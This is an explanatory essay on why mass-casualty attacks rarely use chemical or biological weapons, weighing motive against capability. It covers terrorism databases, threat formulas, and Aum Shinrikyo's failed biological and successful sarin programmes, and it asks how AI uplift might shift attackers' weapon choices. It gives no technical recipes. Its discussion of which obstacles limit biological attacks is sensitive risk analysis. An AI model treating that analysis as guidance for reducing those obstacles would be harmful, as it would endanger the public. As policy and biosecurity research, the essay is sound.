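# Motive and capability in the choice of mass-casualty weapons, and what AI changes

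## What does it mean to say that motive, not capability, limits attacks?

A mass-casualty attack is one meant to kill or injure many people, though researchers set different thresholds for "many". Security agencies divide the weapons into conventional ones, chiefly firearms and explosives, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) ones. Attackers nearly always use conventional weapons. People have worried for decades that this could change, and since about 2023 some of that worry has been about artificial intelligence, because a chatbot can coach a beginner through work that used to take years of training. How much this coaching matters depends on why CBRN attacks have been so rare.

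The gap between the number of people with relevant training and the number of attacks is clearest in biology. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, according to *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a February 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer. More people have advanced training in the field than 25 years ago. Yet the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, remain the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a risk model from the research group GovAI, counts only doctorates in laboratory biology, about 2,600 a year in the United States. It still estimates that some 150,000 people worldwide have both that training and enough money to attempt an attack alone.

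The obvious reason so few trained biologists carry out attacks is that hardly any of them want to, and this is surely right about people with doctorates. The biosecurity researcher David Manheim, discussing terrorism with Transformer, said of people in general, "They're busy." But the number of peaceful biologists doesn't show whether people without the training would attack if they had it, and most of the disagreement about AI is about those people.

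### Motive, capability and uplift

Motive, which much of the literature calls intent, means wanting to carry out a given kind of attack enough to start work on it. Motive for one kind of attack doesn't imply motive for another, so a man who plans to shoot strangers may have no wish to spread a disease. The definition also excludes the much larger number of people who only fantasise, boast or threaten. Righetti sets the threshold at a month of effort towards a weapon. People who meet it still differ a good deal in how long they would persist. Righetti assumes that about half give up with each doubling of the time required, so of a hundred people who would put in one month, about eight would put in twelve.

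A motive in this sense need not be political. Jeffrey Bale, a scholar of extremism, reserves the word "terrorism" for violence that aims to influence an audience beyond its victims, which excludes a massacre committed only to kill. His introduction to Bale, Hynes and Reidy (2019), *Assessing the Risk of Islamist Terrorists Using Human Vectors*, therefore covers criminals and solitary killers as well as terrorist groups. That broader scope is right here because a biological weapon may appeal most to a person who simply wants a great many people dead.

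Capability is the skill, money, materials and organisation needed to carry out an attack. AI mainly affects skill and, to some extent, organisation. Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available tools, so there is no uplift if an ordinary web search would have turned up the same answer. AI companies measure uplift in their safety tests, but a high score is evidence only about capability, not about how many people would use the help.

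### The threat formula

Intelligence analysts have a standard way of putting motive and capability together, which is to multiply them. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traced the equation to a 1958 paper on disarmament by the political scientist J. David Singer, who wrote it as:

Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

NSC-68, a policy paper that President Truman's advisers prepared in 1950, had assessed Soviet intentions and capabilities together before Singer wrote his equation. Singer multiplied the two, which means that if either is zero, so is the threat. A state can therefore become harmless to its rival by losing its weapons or the will to use them. Singer hoped to remove the weapons by moving them into the custody of the United Nations. Greenhough observes that the Cold War threat ended instead because the Soviet Union fell and its intent disappeared.

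Later writers kept motive and capability and added other factors. RAND's *Terrorism Net Assessment* adds access to the chosen target. It finds that scattered individuals may have better access than large organisations but less capability and less commitment to do great harm. Williams (2009), in *Terrorist Threat Analysis*, adds what he calls authority to strike a specific target by a particular mode of attack, and ties the threat to an adversary's culture and constituencies. On that account, a group with the will and the means to attack could still hold back because of the people it answers to.

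Singer's version suits a known rival state. It works less well for a lone actor, meaning a person who plans and carries out an attack without direction from a group, because analysts usually can't identify that person before the attack and so can't estimate their intent. Righetti replaces intent with a rate. The model starts with the number of people who have a given education and enough money. It multiplies that number by the share who could succeed in a laboratory, the share who could also get past the practical obstacles and the police, and a "radicalization rate", which is the share of a population that begins work on an epidemic weapon in a given year. The last two factors are the chance that a release grows into an epidemic, which Righetti defines as at least 10,000 deaths, and the expected number of deaths if it does.

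So "motive is rare" is a claim about the radicalization rate, one of the six numbers in the chain and among the least well known. Righetti grades the evidence for it as low, reports that experts disagree about it, and notes that national security agencies may have unpublished data.

### What a binding constraint is

The claim that motive limits attacks means that motive is the binding constraint: a shortage of motive holds the attack rate down, and easing any other shortage, such as capability, would change the rate little. This is a stronger claim than that motive is rare.

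Suppose a town has a choir of twelve that wants more members, and hundreds of people in the town can read music. If hardly anyone else wants to sing, motive is the binding constraint, and a free app that teaches people to read music will leave the choir at about twelve. But suppose sixty other people want to join and don't because they can't read music. Then the ability to read music is the binding constraint, because the hundreds who have it aren't the people who want to sing, and the app will make the choir much larger. The number of people who can read music is the same in both cases, so you can't use it to tell which constraint is binding. For the same reason, you can't tell from the number of biology doctorates whether motive or capability limits attacks.

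The choir also shows why a constraint can bind for a while and then stop. Once the sixty have joined, the size of the room may keep out the next ten. Similarly, an attacker who gains skill may then run short of money, materials or patience. Real constraints rarely bind completely. Taken literally, Singer's formula implies that they never do, because doubling capability doubles the threat however small the intent.

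### How many attacks, which weapon, how many deaths

Arguments over whether AI "raises the risk" tend not to distinguish among the number of attacks, the weapon attackers choose and the number of people each attack kills. AI could change any one of these without changing the others.

Risk analysts separate the number of attacks from the harm each one does. *Danger Zone*, a review of more than 60 works on terrorism risk from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, gives the common formula for risk as probability times severity. It also cites a study of nearly 400 terrorist groups active between 1968 and 2008, which found that groups attacked more often as they grew in size and experience, but that the severity of a single attack depended on neither. Larger groups killed more people because they attacked more often. The study shows that frequency and severity need not rise together, but it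 is a poor guide to a weapon that spreads by itself, because the groups overwhelmingly used conventional weapons.

The choice of weapon is a separate matter. Transformer describes the average American mass shooter as a lone man in his mid-thirties without particular expertise, and raises the question of whether he would use a biological weapon instead of bullets if he could. Switching from one weapon or target to another when their relative cost or difficulty changes is called substitution. If he switched, the number of attacks would stay the same, but the number of deaths could rise enormously. It could also fall, if he spent a year trying and failing to make a biological weapon instead of carrying out a shooting.

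Factors other than difficulty also affect which weapon attackers choose. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares styles of murder to fads. He notes that serial killing was very common in the 1970s and 1980s and that mass shootings became more common in the 1990s and 2000s, without any change in technology to explain it. He attributes the shift to imitation. If he is right, an easier weapon could go unused for years because attackers had no example to copy, then spread quickly once they had one.

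Attacks can also become deadlier while the attackers and their weapons stay the same, because help with planning applies to any attack, including a bombing. So even if motive limits how many attacks there are, that is no reason to think each will kill as few people as before.

### The two positions

On one view, so few people want to carry out a biological attack that added skill matters little. Bale calls CBRN terrorism "first and foremost" a problem of demand rather than supply, because if violent groups had no interest in such weapons, it would not matter whether they could get the materials or knew how to use them. He complains that his field has studied materials and technical skill at length but has hardly looked at the perpetrators' beliefs. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, applies similar reasoning to AI, drawing on interviews with biosecurity practitioners.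 She argues that people who want to do harm still weigh benefits and drawbacks, and that for almost any purpose a disease compares badly with a gun or a bomb because it is slow, hard to aim, and may infect the attacker's own side. AI also makes the alternatives easier, so it barely changes how the weapons compare. Olvera allows that this could change later, for instance if economic upheaval produced more people with the right kind of grievance.

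The opposing view is that a few people do want to kill on that scale, and that lack of skill has stopped them. Amodei argues that motive and ability may even be negatively correlated. Someone able to cause a plague is probably highly educated and disciplined, with a promising career to lose, and such people seldom want mass murder. The rare, well-known exceptions include Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who became the Unabomber, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995. The "disturbed loner" who does want mass murder lacks the skill. A sufficiently capable AI system would give him that skill, so people would no longer be protected by the fact that the two traits rarely occur together. Amodei would bet against attacks happening as soon as they become possible, but he worries that across millions of people and several years, the motive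 "only has to materialize once".

Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to count against Amodei's claim that ability and motive are negatively correlated. He replies that if success demands great ability, successful attackers will be able people, even if ability is rare among those who want to attack. This reasoning is valid, but it makes the claim hard to test on past attackers. Amodei thinks the best objection to his view is that the people with the most to gain from AI's help may never use it. Few disturbed individuals are suited to months of patient work, and disease does not fit the military fantasies that many violent people have. He accepts all this but calls it flimsy protection, because motives can change for any reason or none.

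One weakness of the first position is that Bale's argument works equally well in reverse, since interest would not matter if nobody had the ability. Olvera says biological weapons are so rare because they are bad weapons and because they are hard to make, and the second reason concerns capability. If difficulty helps prevent attacks, a tool that reduces it removes some of that protection. Amodei's case also has a gap. He worries that there are "potentially a large number" of malicious people of average ability, but he does not estimate how many would choose a biological weapon, which is the number his case most needs.

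Motive, as defined above, may be rare partly because skill is scarce. People seldom start work on a project they believe to be hopeless, and the definition counts anyone who has not started as having no motive. Olvera's calculating attackers would presumably notice if the cost of one weapon fell faster than that of the rest. Righetti allows for something like this. In the scenario where AI coaches people through both the laboratory work and the planning, the radicalization rate for people with a science degree but no doctorate is about double its baseline.

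The historical record provides little evidence for deciding between the two views. Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, which makes it very hard to say whether the barrier was a lack of knowledge or something else.

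## Which weapons do attackers use, and why?

Counts of biological attacks vary with what people include, but all are far smaller than the number of shootings and bombings. The fullest public record is the Global Terrorism Database, which researchers at the University of Maryland compile largely from news reports. *Half-a-Century of Terrorist Attacks* (Tin, Margus and Ciottone, 2021) sorts 168,003 attacks from the database by weapon. Attackers used explosives in 49% of them and firearms in 27%, and these weapons together caused about two thirds of the deaths and four fifths of the injuries. The rest include arson, stabbings, vehicle attacks and attacks with unknown weapons. Attackers used chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons in 0.2% of all the attacks.

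Attacks in the Global Terrorism Database, 1970–2019:

| Weapon | Attacks | Deaths | Injuries | Deaths per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weapons | 168,003 | 339,435 | 496,225 | 2.0 |
| Explosives | 82,217 | 135,807 | 352,500 | 1.7 |
| Suicide bombings (part of the row above) | 5,416 | 52,317 | 107,062 | 9.7 |
| Firearms | about 45,000 | about 92,000 | about 41,000 | 2.0 |
| Chemical | 292 | 284 | 13,267 | 1.0 |
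| Biological | 33 | 9 | 806 | 0.3 |

The firearms casualties are approximate, because they come from subtracting the bombing figures from a combined total for guns and bombs.

Most attacks kill few people or nobody. The average is two deaths per attack, with a standard deviation of about ten, so a small number of very deadly attacks raise the average. Suicide bombings made up one in fifteen bombings but caused nearly two in five bombing deaths. Attackers who wanted to kill more people could therefore do so without giving up explosives.

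Biological attacks have killed very few people, but their average injury count is high. Tin and colleagues found an average of about 29 injuries per biological attack and 50 per chemical attack, compared with three for attacks in general, and concluded that such weapons have an extremely high potential for mass casualties. The biological average comes almost entirely from one attack in 1984, when a religious group in Oregon poisoned about 750 people. All the other biological attacks in the database injured about 55 people in total. The average is therefore a poor guide to the next attack, which could injure far fewer people or far more.

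The weapon also affects how often an attack kills anyone. According to START, the Maryland consortium that runs the database, about 40% of terrorist attacks with firearms in the United States between 1970 and 2014 were lethal, compared with 4% of those without. In other countries the figures were 70% and 28%. The gap reflects the attackers' intentions as well as the weapons because, as START points out, bombers and arsonists may only want to damage property, while people who bring guns more often mean to hurt someone.

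American attackers have shifted from bombings to mass shootings. An article in War on the Rocks, drawn from the book *God, Guns, and Sedition*, counts some 2,500 bombings in one 18-month stretch of 1971 and 1972, many of them by radical left-wing groups. Guns were already easy to buy in 1971, so ease of access can't fully explain the change.

### What the counts leave out

The figure of 33 biological attacks is one of several. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Going Viral* gives 38 for the same database and years, out of more than 200,000 attacks, probably because it keeps doubtful cases that other researchers drop. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a 2015 analysis that counted 42 incidents of bioterrorism between 1972 and 2014 and 24 biological crimes between 1990 and 2015. Only one of the 42 incidents, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed anyone. Estimates of how often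 such events happen range from 0.35 to 3.5 a year, and many of the events are hoaxes, threats or attacks that hurt nobody.

Chemical attacks are also hard to count. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* lists 353 attacks, more than the table above, but only 44 deaths, compared with 284 in the table. It puts the deaths from the 1995 nerve-gas attack in Tokyo at seven, about half the usual figure. When events are this rare, a few coding decisions can change the total severalfold.

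The Global Terrorism Database also has larger gaps. It leaves out violence by states, plots that police stopped before an attack began, and killings with no political, religious or social aim. The last omission matters because biological weapons may appeal most to killers of that kind. *Low-Tech Terrorism* (Hoffman, 2014) reports a broader count by Seth Carus, a researcher at the National Defense University, who included cases involving criminals, officials and mentally ill people as well as terrorists. He found about 200 incidents, mostly poisonings of particular people, with no more than ten deaths and fewer than a thousand illnesses. Including ordinary criminals therefore adds many incidents but hardly any deaths.

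No database lists the people who considered a biological weapon and then gave up or chose a rifle instead, though their reasons would be the most useful to know.

### Four American attacks

In the Combating Terrorism Center's journal, CTC Sentinel (2026), Peter Bergen, a journalist who has long covered al-Qaeda, compared the death tolls of individual attacks. Omar Mateen, who had no training from a terrorist group, killed 49 people with semi-automatic weapons at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in 2016. A man driving a truck killed 14 in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025, and another driver killed eight in Manhattan in 2017. The anthrax letters killed five, although Bruce Ivins, the man the FBI held responsible, was one of the leading US researchers on biological weapons.

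The comparison is a little unfair, because Mateen fired into a crowd while the letters went to journalists and members of Congress, and Ivins may not have been trying to kill as many people as he could. But Mateen killed about ten times as many people without any rare skill, and a would-be attacker who reads the news can see that.

### The gun and the bomb

Terrorists have relied on guns and explosives for more than a century. Hoffman traces the practice back to the revolver that the Russian revolutionary Vera Zasulich fired at the governor of St Petersburg in 1878, and to the dynamite that Irish republicans used to terrorise Victorian London. Guns now fire faster and explosives are more powerful, but most attacks still use one or the other.

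Hoffman offers two "obvious explanations", ease and cost. He adds that terrorists seem to prefer the "tactical assurance" of familiar weapons with modest effects to the risk of failing with exotic ones. He quotes a 1985 observation by Brian Jenkins, who started RAND's terrorism research programme, that terrorists appear "more imitative than innovative". When they do innovate, they tend to find new uses for old methods. The attackers of September 11, 2001 turned airliner hijacking, a familiar crime, into a way of killing thousands.

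Hoffman still calls chemical and biological weapons "mesmerizingly attractive" to al-Qaeda and other groups, and describes efforts to acquire them that continued long after 2001. He thinks attackers fall back on guns and bombs because the alternatives have disappointed nearly everyone who tried them, including armies. Gas caused about 5% of casualties in the First World War and killed fewer than 1% of the Iranians who died in the war with Iraq. These figures are weak evidence about terrorism, since soldiers expected gas and prepared for it. But Hoffman's explanation is about capability more than motive, which implies that some groups would use these weapons if they could make them work.

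### How groups choose

Some groups prefer guns and others prefer bombs. *Choose Your Weapon* (Koehler-Derrick and Milton, 2017) used data on more than 350 terrorist organisations to test whether groups match weapons to their needs. It argues that the choice depends on what a group wants and how many members it has. Shootings expose attackers to more risk, so a group with few recruits can't rely on them through a long campaign. But guns are more precise, so a group that wants to maintain social order needs them. The analysis showed that goals and resources both affected the choice of weapon, although militias and groups whose goals extend beyond national borders did not fit the theory.

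The exception for cross-border groups makes the theory harder to apply to CBRN weapons, because al-Qaeda and the Islamic State are such groups. *Do the Means Match the Ends?*, a study of 600 organisations and 69,540 attacks from 1970 to 2015, addresses groups with maximal goals. It argues that they favour sensational weapons, such as explosives, incendiaries and "perhaps even" chemical or biological weapons. These attract attention from sympathisers and reassure potential state sponsors that the group is strong. Explosives are sensational enough for most purposes, and the claim about chemical and biological weapons is conjecture because every dataset contains so few such attacks.

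In *Rifling Through the Terrorists' Arsenal*, Jackson and Frelinger (2007) examined what attackers use each weapon to do. They took a random sample of 5,000 attacks between 1980 and 2005 from a RAND database and coded the weapon, target and apparent aim from each attack's description. Explosives appeared in 2,336 attacks and firearms in 1,511, while chemical agents appeared in 16 and biological agents in two. Guns and bombs were also among the most versatile weapons. Attackers used them against individuals, crowds, vehicles and buildings, and sometimes to kidnap people or seize control of something rather than to kill. Of the 185 attacks that combined several weapons, 79% involved firearms and none involved a biological agent.

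Jackson and Frelinger then compared the 50 groups with the most attacks in the sample, adding further attacks from the database where a group had too few. The groups used five types of weapon on average, but they differed a great deal. Belgium's Communist Combatant Cells used only explosives, while Hizballah used most of the types on the list. The paper describes three "technology strategies" behind such differences:

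- **Variety** means keeping many kinds of weapon, so that the right one is available when an opportunity comes up. Skills fade without practice, so this suits large groups that attack often.
- **Versatility** means relying on a few weapons that can do many jobs. Nearly all the groups with three types or fewer used guns, explosives or both far more than average.
- **Specialisation** means learning enough about one weapon to adapt it to each operation, as the Provisional IRA did with mortars.

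A biological weapon fits badly with all three. It is useful for few of the things terrorist groups do, and a group that used one only once in ten years would struggle to keep the skill. This is an inference from Jackson and Frelinger's scheme, because two biological attacks are too few to analyse.

The researchers acknowledge that their data have weaknesses. They had to guess attackers' aims from news reports, and they usually gave attackers the benefit of the doubt about what they had meant to hit. Before 1998 the database covers only international attacks, so it misses much of what groups did at home. These problems affect the comparison between groups more than the overall ranking of weapons, which closely matches the Maryland figures.

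### Why a poison or a disease compares badly

Suppose a planner can choose between a shooting with an 80% chance of killing ten people and a biological attack with a 2% chance of killing 500. In this invented example, the shooting would kill eight people on average and the biological attack ten, so a planner who cared only about the average would choose the biological attack. But reliability also matters, because the biological attack would fail 98% of the time and many attackers get only one attempt. Failure also wastes a group's time and money, and may lead the police to its members. *Strategic and Political Disincentives to Using NBC Weapons* (Gurr and Cole, 2000) lists unfamiliarity and unpredictable effects among the reasons terrorists have avoided nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

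Attackers also have reasons to avoid slow weapons. Someone can drive into a crowd with almost no preparation. But a project that lasts months gives informants and the police more chances to notice it, and gives the attacker more time to lose heart or quarrel with accomplices. Disease adds a further delay between the attack and its effects, so it poorly suits an attacker who wants to see the result or die in the act.

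Most groups also care who gets hurt. Gurr and Cole note that many secular groups focus on political and military targets, and that even the violence of racist right-wing groups is not completely indiscriminate. Nobody can confine a contagious disease to the enemy the way a gunman can pick out a victim. Armies have had the same trouble. Hoffman recounts that a Japanese germ attack in China in 1942 sickened some 10,000 of Japan's own soldiers and killed nearly 2,000.

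An attack meant to send a message also has to be recognisable as an attack. An explosion is unmistakable, and the group that caused it can claim it within the hour. People may mistake a deliberate outbreak of disease for a natural one, and the group must then persuade them otherwise. In a companion chapter, *Strategic and Tactical Motivations and Disincentives to Using NBC Weapons*, Gurr and Cole describe terrorist violence as a way to show supporters and enemies that a cause is alive and the group still active. Bombing a symbolic building does this well. Terrorists also use violence to force concessions from governments, which is hard to do unless the government knows who it is dealing with.

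A group that depends on a population for money, shelter and recruits has to consider what that population will tolerate. Gurr and Cole say that most secular and ethno-nationalist groups want popular support, and so should have limited interest in weapons suited to indiscriminate mass killing. They think this restraint is strongest for secular groups without a racist ideology, and allow that other considerations may override it in other cases.

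Fear of retaliation also discourages chemical and biological attacks. Governments may respond to one much more harshly than to another bombing, and a group with leaders and bases has a lot to lose. But the threat of retaliation did not stop al-Qaeda from attacking the United States in 2001, when it had a safe haven in Afghanistan to lose, and it has little effect on an attacker who expects to die.

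A lone actor may feel few of these pressures. He has no members or territory to protect, and often no supporters whose opinion he values. If he doesn't care who dies, he has no need to control the effects. The remaining deterrents are that the weapon is slow and will probably fail, and more skill could reduce both problems. The political reasons for avoiding disease are therefore weakest for the "disturbed loner" Amodei worries about. The group studies can't show how such a person would choose, because their subjects were organisations.

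### "A lot of people watching"

For decades the best-known explanation of terrorist restraint was Jenkins's remark that terrorists wanted "a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead". He made it at a meeting at Los Alamos in 1975, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Calmly taking terror's measure* (2008), and he was thinking about nuclear weapons. In *Will Terrorists Go Nuclear?*, Jenkins (1975) argued that the main attraction of a nuclear threat was the fear and publicity that the word "nuclear" would produce, and that few terrorists had any interest in destruction on that scale. *A Lot of People Watching* (Hobson, 2023), a history of the idea, notes that Jenkins considered alarming hoaxes the most likely form of nuclear terrorism. The many hoaxes among recorded biological incidents fit that view, because a hoax gets much of the publicity of a real attack with almost no resources.

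Jenkins later explained the reasoning more fully. Terrorists of the 1970s had a moral code and a self-image to protect. They also wanted to hold the group together, keep the sympathy of the people they claimed to represent, and avoid public outrage that would lead to a crackdown. In 1985 he still thought that killing large numbers of people with chemical or biological weapons would not serve most groups' purposes (Los Angeles Times, 1985). In *The Future Course of International Terrorism*, Jenkins (1985) forecast that large-scale attacks would become more common while weapons stayed much the same. That forecast has held up well, with the Tokyo attack as the main exception.

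Jenkins's famous sentence has held up less well. Miller's *Catastrophe Update*, a review of one of Jenkins's later books, describes how Hoffman challenged it in the 1990s. Hoffman argued that religious terrorists would kill on a larger scale than nationalists or left-wing revolutionaries had, citing the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and the Tokyo attack. *This Time It Is Different*, a RAND commentary published in the month of the September 11 attacks, also blamed religious fanaticism for eroding the limits terrorists had once set themselves. By 2006 Jenkins had changed his mind, writing in *The New Age of Terrorism* that many terrorists had come to want both "a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead".

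He gives several reasons for the change. Long, brutal conflicts hardened the people in them, and the more squeamish members left. Terrorism became so common that a group needed more deaths to make the news. Ethnic hatred and religious fanaticism replaced political programmes. According to Hobson, Jenkins had already warned that constant coverage would dull the effect of attacks and might push terrorists towards deadlier ones.

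The weapons changed much less than the death tolls. By Jenkins's account, the worst attacks killed tens of people in the 1970s, hundreds in the 1980s and thousands in 2001. He told the Los Angeles Times in 2008 that terrorists were doing nothing they could not have done thirty years earlier, and that the big difference was motivation. This is an expert's judgement, not a measurement, and it largely leaves out what groups had learned from one another about organising large attacks. Still, it is good evidence that a capability can go unused for a long time because few people want to use it, and that the number who do can grow.

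If many terrorists now want mass deaths, reluctance to kill can't explain why they so rarely use chemical or biological weapons. RAND's *Mumbai's Terrifying Logic* (2008) reports that the surviving member of the team that attacked Mumbai in 2008 said they were ordered to kill as many people as possible. The team used guns, grenades and bombs. Jenkins describes exercises in which analysts play terrorists and plan attacks. Some ideas that had seemed frightening turn out to be unattractive or hard to plan, and he suspects that real groups also consider many methods and return to familiar ones.

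Even some people who approve of mass killing show restraint. Jenkins notes that the most fanatical jihadists argue over how many Muslim deaths they can accept, and that some terrorists kill fewer people than they could. Groups without such scruples have mostly practical reasons to avoid biological weapons.

### Difficulty is one of the costs

Attackers made all these choices when biological weapons were beyond the reach of nearly everyone. An attacker who picks a rifle may have no wish to spread disease, however easy it became, or he may think he would fail. Either attack is recorded as a shooting, and because the difficulty has been high throughout, we can't tell from the record how many attackers had each reason.

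In the invented example above, the biological attack had a 2% chance of success. If better help raised that to 20%, the expected number of deaths would rise from ten to 100, compared with eight for the shooting. A planner who had chosen the shooting because it was reliable might then switch to the biological attack, even though his motive had not changed. The time required also matters, because on Righetti's assumption about persistence, halving it would double the number of attackers who complete a project.

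AI may also make conventional attacks easier, as Olvera argues, but shootings are already easy and usually work, so AI can improve them less. The same help could make a much bigger difference to a weapon that nearly always fails, provided that it addresses the cause of the failures.

However, even the easiest attacks are rare. After attackers drove into pedestrians on London Bridge in 2017, Jenkins (2017) pointed out in *Why Aren't There More Terrorist Attacks Like the One in London?* that such an attack takes little skill or preparation and that vehicles are available everywhere. If a lack of skill were all that held people back, there would be many more attacks of this kind. Their rarity is strong evidence that few people want to kill strangers at all, but much weaker evidence about which weapon those few would choose if they had more options.

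Bergen concludes from the same history that terrorists failed to build true weapons of mass destruction because "the barriers to entry were so high". He cites Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian's view that terrorists rarely pioneer technology but often adopt it capably. On that view, terrorists might ignore a difficult weapon for decades and adopt it once others had made it easy. The best test is an attacker who wanted such a weapon and had the money and scientists to pursue it, because a lack of interest can't explain the result.

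## What does Aum Shinrikyo show?

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, comes closer than any other known group to passing that test. Its leader badly wanted biological weapons and had money and scientists. The cult worked on these weapons on and off from 1990 and apparently harmed nobody with them. It also made sarin, a nerve agent, and killed more than 20 people with it in 1994 and 1995. Some people conclude that biological weapons are too difficult even for a rich group. Others conclude that a determined group will find a weapon that works, or that groups like this almost never arise.

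### From a yoga studio to murder

Chizuo Matsumoto, a partially blind practitioner of acupuncture and Chinese medicine, opened a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s and later renamed himself Shoko Asahara. The nonproliferation scholar Philipp Bleek writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that Aum was peaceful at first and attracted people who felt their lives lacked purpose. It had about 4,000 members by 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan alone by 1995, with some two dozen properties and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Bergen writes in CTC Sentinel that followers donated hundreds of millions of dollars and that the cult deliberately recruited talented graduates.

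In 1985 Asahara predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers could help avert. He later taught that it was inevitable and that only Aum's members would survive, and finally that members should bring it about. He wanted to start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union and expected to emerge from the ruins as a new Christ, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat*. Most of the political reasons for avoiding disease as a weapon therefore mattered little to him.

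The violence began on a small scale. In late 1988 a follower accidentally drowned during a ritual, and Asahara, afraid of attracting the authorities' attention, had the body secretly burned. Early the next year members killed the dead man's best friend, who had lost faith and tried to leave. A few months later they killed a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and their one-year-old son. Bleek thinks that each crime made the next one easier. Each crime also made it harder for those involved to leave, because they were now criminals too.

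In 1990 Aum ran for seats in Japan's parliament, spent millions of dollars and won only a token number of votes. Bleek thinks this humiliation is probably why the cult went from preparing to survive the apocalypse to trying to start it. Asahara ordered work on a biological weapon soon afterwards. He already had the followers, money and property the project would need, so the motive came after the resources.

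### Two weapons programmes

Aum's interest in weapons was broad and often absurd. Members looked into plasma guns, giant orbiting mirrors and earthquake machines, and the cult bought land in Australia hoping to find uranium. It also bought assault rifles, equipment to make more, and a military helicopter. Bleek describes a group with a short attention span that gave little thought to technical difficulties.

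The biological programme failed. In 1990 members released what they hoped was a deadly toxin near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religious group. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, and the authorities noticed nothing. That autumn police arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, without knowing that Aum was building a chemical weapons plant there. Aum's leaders took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled their chemical and biological facilities. They started again in 1992, this time with anthrax, and when that also failed they went back to the toxin. Neighbours of one cult building complained of a foul smell, and police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

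The chemical programme did produce a working weapon. On the night of 27 June 1994, members released sarin in a residential part of Matsumoto, a city in central Japan, to kill the judges in a case against the cult. The judges survived, but eight other people died, one of them in 2008. *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, a summary by Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency, gives the number of injured as 140, based on criminal trial records. Other counts exceed 500.

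On 20 March 1995, Aum members released sarin in five train cars on three Tokyo subway lines during the morning rush hour. The agency reports 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured, counting as injured the people who received payments under a law to compensate Aum's victims. Jiji Press' *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary* gives 14 dead and more than 6,000 injured. The number of injured depends on who counts as a victim. At least 27 people died in all the crimes for which prosecutors indicted the cult, according to ICSA, an association that studies cults.

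Both sarin attacks had a practical purpose as well as a religious background. The first was meant to kill judges, and the second was meant partly to disrupt a police investigation. Asahara's beliefs explain why the cult had a nerve agent, but its legal troubles strongly influenced when it attacked.

### What the prisoners told researchers

Much of what we know about the biological programme comes from a single research project. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led it for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. Fox News reported that the Japanese authorities gave his team rare access to senior cult members in a Tokyo prison from 2008. The researchers also corresponded with former leaders. Bleek, who worked on the early stages, says apparently nobody had questioned these people in detail about the biological work before. Japanese officials had been more interested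 in the chemical programme because it had killed people.

The project's report appeared in 2011, and *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) is its expanded second edition. The witnesses were recalling events from about fifteen years earlier, and some were on death row. The researchers acknowledge gaps and uncertainties. Few of these can now be resolved, because Japan executed Asahara and 12 of his followers in 2018 (ABC News, *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*). Masami Tsuchiya, the chemist who made the cult's sarin, was one of them.

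The CNAS report's ten main observations, reprinted in Wittes (2011), *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*, are mostly about people. Aum's leaders did the key work on both programmes themselves, which helped keep it secret but limited them to the skills of a few people in an organisation of thousands. Bleek estimates that about a dozen members of the inner circle personally carried out the attacks and murders, while ordinary members helped in the production buildings, often without knowing what they were making.

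Asahara's authority had a similar drawback. He could start and fund a programme without persuading anyone, but power and money went to people with poor judgement. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that the leaders often exaggerated the progress of their own projects to please him, and there was little open dissent to correct them. When the top members turned to violence, they readily brought other leaders along, and they persuaded, isolated or killed those who objected. Danzig and his colleagues found no sign that anyone specifically resisted moving from conventional weapons to biological and chemical ones.

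The police hindered Aum more than they realised, although the report calls their pursuit of the cult "remarkably lax". The columnist David Ignatius, whom Wittes quotes, points out that the police had evidence of the chemical work but that no Japanese law specifically banned making poison gas. Still, occasional police action, and even the fear of it, repeatedly made the cult shelve its programmes. Aum might have had more success without that pressure, so its results reflect both its limited skill and its fear of being caught.

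Danzig and colleagues concluded that terrorists who want to kill many people will probably find chemical weapons more accessible than biological ones. They estimated, as a rule of thumb, that conventional bombs take days to make, chemical weapons weeks, biological weapons months and nuclear weapons years. At the report's launch, Danzig said that a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe, while biology takes "a hands-on feel". This feel is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people gain through practice and can't get from written instructions.

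A single cult is a weak basis for ranking classes of weapon. Aum's biological programme might have done worse than its chemical one partly because its chemists were better suited to their work than its biologists were. The man in charge of the biological work had done doctoral studies, but in a different branch of biology from the one the cult's projects required. The report says that the reasons for the disparity are complex. Still, the finding is consistent with the Global Terrorism Database, where chemical attacks outnumber biological ones by about nine to one.

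### Was capability the limit?

Bergen argues that Aum shows how even terrorists with real scientific knowledge and a great deal of money could not build a true weapon of mass destruction, and could only cause panic with smaller chemical or biological attacks. The evidence from this one group strongly supports his reading. Neither a more fanatical Asahara nor another hundred million dollars would have done much to change the result of the biological programme.

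Bleek calls the cult's failure overdetermined, meaning that if it had overcome the first obstacle, others would probably have stopped it later. His account suggests that more skill would have had to help with several obstacles at once to change the outcome. A tool that removed only one might have made no difference, but one that helped throughout the work could have made a large difference.

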